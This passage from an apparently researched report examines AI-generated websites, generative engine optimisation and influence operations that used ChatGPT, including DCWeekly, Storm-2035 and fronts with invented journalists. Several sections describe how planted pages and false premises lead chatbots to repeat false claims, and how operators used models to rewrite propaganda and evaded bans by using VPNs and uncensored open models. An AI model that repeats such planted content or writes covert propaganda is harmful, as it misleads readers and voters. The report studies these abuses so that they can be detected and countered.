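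*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates how much text is machine-written across the whole web, including pages that have nothing to do with news. Its sample is 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 2019 to August 2026. It counts any page whose text a language model wrote or edited, which would include both a false story about a murder and a dog-walking service's home page edited with ChatGPT. The share of such pages has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than five points a year in the two years before.

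Most of that growth comes from obscure websites. The researchers sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high when many well-connected sites link to a site. In the least connected group, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected group. This is mildly reassuring because obscure sites usually have few visitors, though a content farm with few incoming links could still get a large audience from Google Discover.

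Because of these differences, one figure cannot be converted into another. If an operator set up 1,000 French news sites with ten pages each, purely to sell links, Manach's list could grow by 1,000. NewsGuard's list would not grow until its system found the sites, and the 10,000 pages would barely change the percentage for the whole web.

Comparing the number of fake local news sites with the number of daily newspapers overstates the share of sites that are fake, because many towns have a weekly paper, a broadcaster or an online outlet instead of a daily. O'Connor wrote in 2024 that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. This seems to rest on a NewsGuard count of 1,265 pink slime sites, which exceeded the number of daily newspapers left in the United States. The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues started from a list of 6,175 American newspaper websites.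 If all of those still worked, only about one site in six would be fake, and counting broadcasters and online outlets would lower that share further.

### Writing for search engines and chatbots

Some publishers now write partly for software. A chatbot can repeat a false claim if its developer trained it on pages that contain the claim, or if it finds such a page when it searches the web. Companies already try to exploit this to sell things by writing pages that chatbots are likely to mention, which they call generative engine optimisation (GEO). *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that brands and publishers are competing to influence what chatbots recommend. Manach told Jordaan that two of the largest French news publishers sell GEO as a service.

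In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and European sanctions for its part in disinformation campaigns. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the investigation. The documents, dated 2023 to 2026, describe plans for networks of news sites, imitation think tanks and reference sites that look like Wikipedia. The sites were meant to attract search traffic and influence chatbots with false information about politicians and current events.

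The plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, with hundreds of edits a month. For Armenia, the agency planned a reference site with misleading material about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan and other politicians. One imitation think tank rewrote work by respected Western institutes and added conclusions that suited the Kremlin. This resembles the partisan rewriting in the Port Ellery example, except that here the original research lends credibility to the added conclusions.

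The documents are much better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what it achieved. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online, but their hosting company later blocked them. According to the documents, a false story that President Zelensky's mother had bought two flats in Dubai received around 86 million views. But a contractor has an incentive to report large numbers to its client, and some of that reach came from members of the network sharing the story.

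Chatbots sometimes cite American political sites too. In October 2026 NPR, the public radio network, reported on sites that were boosting Democratic candidates. ChatGPT cited them, while Google's products largely did not. These citations show which sources a chatbot uses, but they don't establish that a machine wrote the pages. Google's Discover had earlier recommended many AI-generated sites. By Manach's count, they made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites it recommended most in the summer of 2025.

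A chatbot's accuracy on recent news depends heavily on what its search finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories in February 2026. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. In a separate test without web search, accuracy dropped to between 51% and 61%. More than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source, and a chatbot that found the right source almost always gave the right answer.

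This suggests that a chatbot that finds a planted page may report its contents just as faithfully. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test that, but they put subtle false premises into some of the questions. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A person who has already read a false story may ask a question with such a premise.

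In 2024, NewsGuard tested whether chatbots repeat planted claims by asking ten of them about false stories from Dougan's network, which by then had 167 sites, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some repeated the stories. But the testers chose those stories because they knew the network had spread them, and most people will never ask about them. Other tests have found that planting claims has only a small effect.

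Both results make sense if the effect depends on what else has been written about a subject. If someone asks a chatbot why Port Ellery raised its bus fares, the answer will probably be based on the council's minutes, the budget and the local newspaper, which a few fake sites would have trouble outweighing. But if the question is about an invented secret meeting between the mayor and a paving company, the chatbot may repeat the fake sites' version because nobody else has written about it. A propagandist should therefore do best with invented events, and in languages with few reliable pages.

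The BBC test offers some indirect support for the point about languages. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, with 79% correct compared with 89% to 91% elsewhere, and in Hindi they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Chatbots might similarly cite an imitation Wikipedia in Armenian if search engines ranked it highly.

### How many people read these sites

Counts of sites don't show how many people visit them or how long they stay. The best figures on this come from France. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) combined Manach's list with data from Médiamétrie, an audience measurement company that has 20,000 people's permission to record everything they do online. Of the 8,900 sites then on the list, the study covered 251 that had been among the 1,000 sites Google Discover recommended most.

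In October 2025, 15.7 million people, nearly a quarter of the French population, visited at least one of these sites. Together, the sites would have ranked eighth among French news sites, though their daily audience was much smaller.

| Average day, October 2025 | News sites | AI-generated sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visitors | 17.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Pages per visitor | 10 | 3 |
| Time per visitor | 11 min 14 s | 1 min 15 s |
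| Time per page | 68 s | 25 s |

In total, people spent about 1% as much time on the AI-generated sites as on news sites, calculated by multiplying visitors by time. Visitors to the AI-generated sites spent about 25 seconds on a page, enough to read the headline and perhaps a hundred words. The persuasion experiments had people read a whole propaganda article, so they probably overstate the effect of such a short visit, though a false headline can still leave an impression.

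On a given day, 84% of visitors to these sites also visited a news site, compared with 36% of all internet users. The visitors were older than the news audience, with 74% aged 50 or over. Google was the previous site in 77% of visits and Meta's platforms in 10%, so a few companies could cut these sites off from most of their audience by changing what they recommend.

The audience seems to be growing. Manach told Jordaan that it reached 23 million people a month in April 2026, almost 40% of the population. Some of that increase may come from measuring more sites, because he and Krug had proposed extending the study to about 8,800.

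Readership was also uneven. The most popular site had 4.4 million visitors in October 2025, while 87% of the sites that panel members visited had fewer than 250,000. Médiamétrie could measure 231 of the 251 sites, and nobody on the panel visited 45 of them between January and October. Google had recommended the 251 sites heavily, so many of the other 8,600 or so on Manach's list probably had hardly any readers.

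Flynn and Fischer report that DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, found more than five times as many low-quality AI sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but only four times as much traffic, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. The sites' monthly requests for ads rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. Ad requests don't measure the number of readers, because one page can request several ads and automated programs also load pages.

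No comparable figures exist for America's fake local news sites. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told GBH that their reach is currently limited, but that their owners could switch them to harder propaganda if the sites gained an audience. Even exact visitor numbers would not count people who get a story second-hand. For example, anyone who saw Abrams's post before she deleted it saw a story from a Local Report site, though very few voters in Georgia may have visited one.

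## Influence operations known to have used language models

Dozens of influence operations have used language models to write, translate or edit text. In the best-documented cases, people still decided what to say and did most of the work of distributing it. Because investigators caught these operations in progress, the cases show how real propagandists use language models, which experiments and counts of websites can't show.

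### How investigators find them

Suppose an operator asks ChatGPT for a column attacking the Port Ellery fare rise, publishes it under an invented name and shares it from twenty fake accounts. OpenAI can see the request and the language the operator wrote it in, but not who reads the column. The social media company can see that the twenty accounts behave alike, but can't tell whether a language model wrote the column. An outside researcher has only the published text, and must match it with other articles or hope that the operator makes a mistake.

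Investigators often need one another's findings. Microsoft was the first to report some of the websites of an Iranian operation it calls Storm-2035. OpenAI drew on that information in August 2024 when it banned ChatGPT accounts used to write articles for the sites. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the company could then connect the websites with accounts on X and Instagram, which nobody had done before. Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022.

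OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could serve innocent or abusive purposes. To tell which, investigators usually need to know where the text went afterwards.

### Rating how far an operation spread

OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The scale runs from 1 to 6, and OpenAI describes the lower categories as follows.

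| Category | Where the operation was active | Did real people pick it up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform | Little evidence of it |
| 2 | Several platforms | No evidence of it |
| 3 | Several platforms | Some signs of it |

OpenAI rated none of the first five operations it reported, in May 2024, above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026 it had given a 4 to a campaign that placed articles in real outlets and a 5 to one that drew a public response from a politician. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports both ratings and puts the total number of operations OpenAI has exposed at 30.

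The scale measures how far a campaign spread, whether or not anyone believed it. It also covers the whole operation, including what people did without a model, so a high rating doesn't mean the model contributed much.

### DCWeekly and its rewritten stories

In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly.org, a supposedly American news site with fictitious journalists, belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that the site had published between April and November 2023. They had downloaded the articles before the exposure, when the operators presumably did not know they were being watched.

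Most of the articles were probably there to make the site look real. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

Until September 20, 2023, every story on DC Weekly was copied from a small group of websites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Sometimes the operators replaced the source's name with DC Weekly's. From that day on, searching for a sentence from a DC Weekly story found no copy elsewhere. But many stories had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article another outlet had published the same day, so a person or a program was rewriting other outlets' articles.

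The operators then gave away that they were using a language model. One article published that day contained a notice crediting OpenAI's GPT-3 and mentioning Fox News. Others included notes from the model to its user. In one, the model wrote that the article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians", and in another that it favoured Republicans and Trump over Democrats and Biden. CSET had tested GPT-3 on this kind of slanted rewriting two years earlier. Leaked notes also showed that a model was rating source stories for importance. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax agency scored 75, and the operators presumably used such scores to choose what to publish.

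After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. Wack and colleagues chose this baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

The increase more likely came from stories being easier to find than from articles being easier to write, since copying and pasting takes even less work than running a model. Earlier, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, and few websites supplied them. With a model, they could add the slant themselves to a report from Fox News or one translated from Russian state media. Wack and colleagues also acknowledge that something else about the operation may have changed at the same time.

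They conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics too. A program sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated how much of each article belonged to each. From these shares they calculated the article's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article that sticks to one topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average went from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

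But this measures the variety of topics within each article, and a newspaper's range depends on variety between articles. A site with one story purely about bus fares, one purely about football and one purely about the weather would score zero. The higher average might only mean that the model's versions went off topic more. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range, because the operators began drawing on mainstream outlets as well as hyperpartisan ones.

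A second program scored each article from 0 to 1 on how strongly it concerned a given subject. Between June and October, the average for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the average for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the new sources may simply have carried more of them.

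To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both kinds substantially increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible with both. Practised partisan writers at other outlets had written most of the older articles, so coming close to them was a good result for the model. With only ten articles of each kind, all on one subject, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

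At DCWeekly, people set the slant and chose which outlets to take stories from, and the model rewrote, translated and scored the stories. The study doesn't link the model to the invention of the yacht story, which helped the operation far more than any of the rewritten articles did.

### Storm-2035, with articles for both sides

Unlike DCWeekly's operators, those behind Storm-2035 wrote for opposing political camps. In August 2024, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that the operation was using to write English articles of 700 to 900 words, mainly about the United States and often about the candidates in that year's election. The articles appeared on five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative. The accounts also wrote comments for more than a dozen false personas on X, including supporters of both main presidential candidates. The operation's Instagram persona supported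 Scottish independence.

Hardly anybody noticed. OpenAI found no evidence that people were sharing the articles widely, and the posts it shows got little or no response. One operator nevertheless asked ChatGPT for an article saying that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found that article online. (Shares are an incomplete measure of readership, since they leave out anyone who found an article through a search engine.)

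OpenAI reported on the operation twice more, in *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), and *STORM-2035* (2025).

| Reported | What ChatGPT wrote | Where it appeared | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Long articles in English, comments in English and Spanish | Five websites, X and Instagram | Low end of 2 |
| February 2025 | A small number of articles and posts, in several languages | Websites and X | Low end of 2 |
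| June 2025 | Short posts in English and Spanish | X only | 1 |

The February case involved five accounts. One was used to write for both a Storm-2035 website and the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that Reuters had exposed in 2018 and that investigators had considered separate. Its operator published reworded versions of ChatGPT's articles, possibly to avoid detection. Rewording makes it harder for a provider to match its output with what appears online. Some of the accounts were used only occasionally for propaganda and more often for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish.

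By June the operators were asking for about a dozen posts at a time. A typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. One account that usually posed as a Scot posted in Spanish, which may have been a mistake.

In this operation the model wrote much of the text. People chose the subjects, typed the requests in Persian, and ran the websites and accounts. They had cheap articles in several languages and sites for both political camps but almost no readers, as sceptics of the argument about cheap text would have predicted. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had told KQED in 2024, when speaking about the company's first cases, that AI could increase the volume of text and improve translations but didn't solve the main problem, which was distribution.

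### Invented journalists in real outlets

An operator without readers can borrow an established outlet's reputation by imitating it. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copied the look of real news sites and used OpenAI's tools to translate articles, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China* (2024). The model helped with the text, but the deception depended on the copied design.

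A group in Iran placed articles in real outlets. OpenAI described the group, along with a Russian operation in Latin America, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Antoniuk (2026) gives the report's main figures in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The group published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, but one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

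Most of the seven had biographies that placed them in the United States, and the operators gave them social media accounts. One was "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts that a small Florida newspaper ran his column warning Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. *Erfundene Journalisten* (Iran Journal, 2026) reports that another, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

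The operators used ChatGPT mainly to edit long articles. They also used it to write the emails offering those articles to editors and to draft internal reports. The revisions don't show whether a person or another model wrote the original drafts. People chose the outlets and built up the false identities, and editors had to accept the articles.

Some of the articles appeared without an editor's review. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Hoskins posted in the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish. But the British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. The total of nearly 100 also includes republished articles, so the group wrote fewer than that and probably persuaded far fewer editors.

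Volume doesn't explain this campaign's spread. Over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied, DCWeekly published an average of about 94 articles a day, so its daily output roughly matched what the Iranian group placed in 15 months. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. The same operators used the same model for both, but the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers.

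How much the model helped is debatable. Darren Linvill of the Media Forensics Hub, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that the model gave the group authentic-sounding English, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years ago. OpenAI stressed that both operations in its report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Russian military intelligence had already placed articles by invented journalists without a language model. Linvill and OpenAI can both be right, since a model can make an old method available to people whose English used to reveal that they were foreign. Comparing the group's drafts with the published articles would show how much the model helped.

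A model would have had little reason to refuse to write a column warning about the consequences of a war, since such a column can be an honest opinion. The deception was in the byline, so an editor who checked only the column's facts would have missed it.

### A think tank whose staff did not know

The Russian operation in the same report used a front called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Russian operatives appeared to control it through an invented person named Mia Clark. They recruited researchers in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. According to Antoniuk, much of what the center published was the researchers' original work.

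The operatives mostly used ChatGPT for office work. They had it write reports to an unidentified superior about what they had achieved. Less often, they used it to make fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the fakes circulated widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

If their own account is right, their most successful hoax began in May 2026, when they emailed schools in Peru from a false address, posing as a regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles revile him. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people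 who professed support for Bandera.

The hoax earned the operation a rating of 5, the highest OpenAI had given. But a short official-looking email would have been easy to write without a language model, and most of the hoax's reach came from a school, two sets of journalists and a politician reacting to a real event. The rating is therefore poor evidence that language models make propaganda spread further. OpenAI also warned that the operatives took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports to their superior don't reliably show what they achieved.

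### An institute that copied its articles

A front organisation can fill its website with copied articles instead of generating them with a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) exposed accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The institute credited some to the wrong author, including an article on migration that it attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

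The website also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, with reports attacking France, Germany and other countries. OpenAI's models hadn't written those either. One text called what Germans know as the traffic light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. No German or English writer would do that, so the operators had probably translated the text by machine and not read the result carefully.

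The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles, and told it to remove any sign that they were Russian. The posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of category 3, above anything Storm-2035 had achieved with its generated articles.

The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank, according to Fortune (2026). But one of its listed authors did not know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her, and other listed experts had died before the institute existed. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected with the operators in Russia.

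Copied articles are useful to a propagandist because they are free, experts wrote them, and a detector would probably label most of them human-written. A count of AI-generated websites could therefore miss a site like this one. But anyone can find the original by searching for a sentence from the copy, which is no longer possible once a model has reworded the article.

### What account bans achieve

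OpenAI banned the accounts it found in each of these cases, but some of the operators came back. Storm-2035's operators were using new accounts within a year. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that also returned after a ban and used other companies' AI tools to make videos. Blocking whole countries has little effect either. OpenAI offers no access from Russia, but the operators of both the think tank and the Burke Institute used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get access.

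In less than a year, what OpenAI could see of Storm-2035 shrank from long articles on five websites to short posts on one platform. This may mean that bans still help, but OpenAI noted that the operators had begun to keep their different tasks more separate, so the June 2025 accounts may have been only one part of the work. The operators could have moved the articles to another provider, or to an open model on their own computers. If so, the ratings fell partly because OpenAI could see less of the operation.

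Bans delay operators somewhat, and the investigation behind a ban can be more useful than the ban. Middle East Monitor took down the invented journalists' author pages after the October report, and OpenAI shared its findings on both operations with the authorities. Publicity also has limits. DCWeekly's operators soon had several new sites that worked the same way, and Hoskins's posts on Daily Kos were still online when NPR published its story.

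A provider that bans an account can no longer see what the operator does next. It could leave the account open to learn more, but then it would be knowingly helping to write propaganda. Publishing the findings promptly is a reasonable compromise, because platforms, editors and researchers can then look for the same people elsewhere. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations on the Burke Institute case argues that AI companies should publish such findings routinely, as social media companies already do.

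### What these cases leave out

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which chooses which cases of misuse of its own product to publish and rates them itself. It has an interest in showing that it catches propagandists and that its models don't help them much. In May 2024, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* summed up the company's first cases with the phrase "no significant audience increase due to our services". That may well have been true, and OpenAI later gave operations a 4 and a 5, though such ratings were not good publicity. Outsiders can check the published articles, as NPR and other newsrooms did, but not the requests to the model, which are the only direct evidence of what it contributed.

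The cases also include only operations that somebody detected. DCWeekly's operators left the model's notes in their articles, and the Russian operatives in Latin America described their secret work to an American company's chatbot so that it would write their reports. More careful operators would be less likely to appear in the record. It is hard to say whether they also reach more people, because skill should help them, but a campaign that fools a large audience is more likely to attract investigators.

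The largest gap concerns open models, because no provider sees what an operator asks them to write. Investigators have only the accounts and the published text. They could still match that text with its sources, as Wack and colleagues did, whichever model rewrote it. Identifying the model would be much harder, because even the best software often attributes an open model's writing to the wrong company. But it is sometimes possible. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, reported in 2025 that CopyCop, the Russian network to which DCWeekly belonged, was running its own uncensored models based on Meta's open Llama 3. Leaked documents can also fill part of this gap by showing what an operator intended, whatever software it used, as they did for the Social Design Agency's planned websites.
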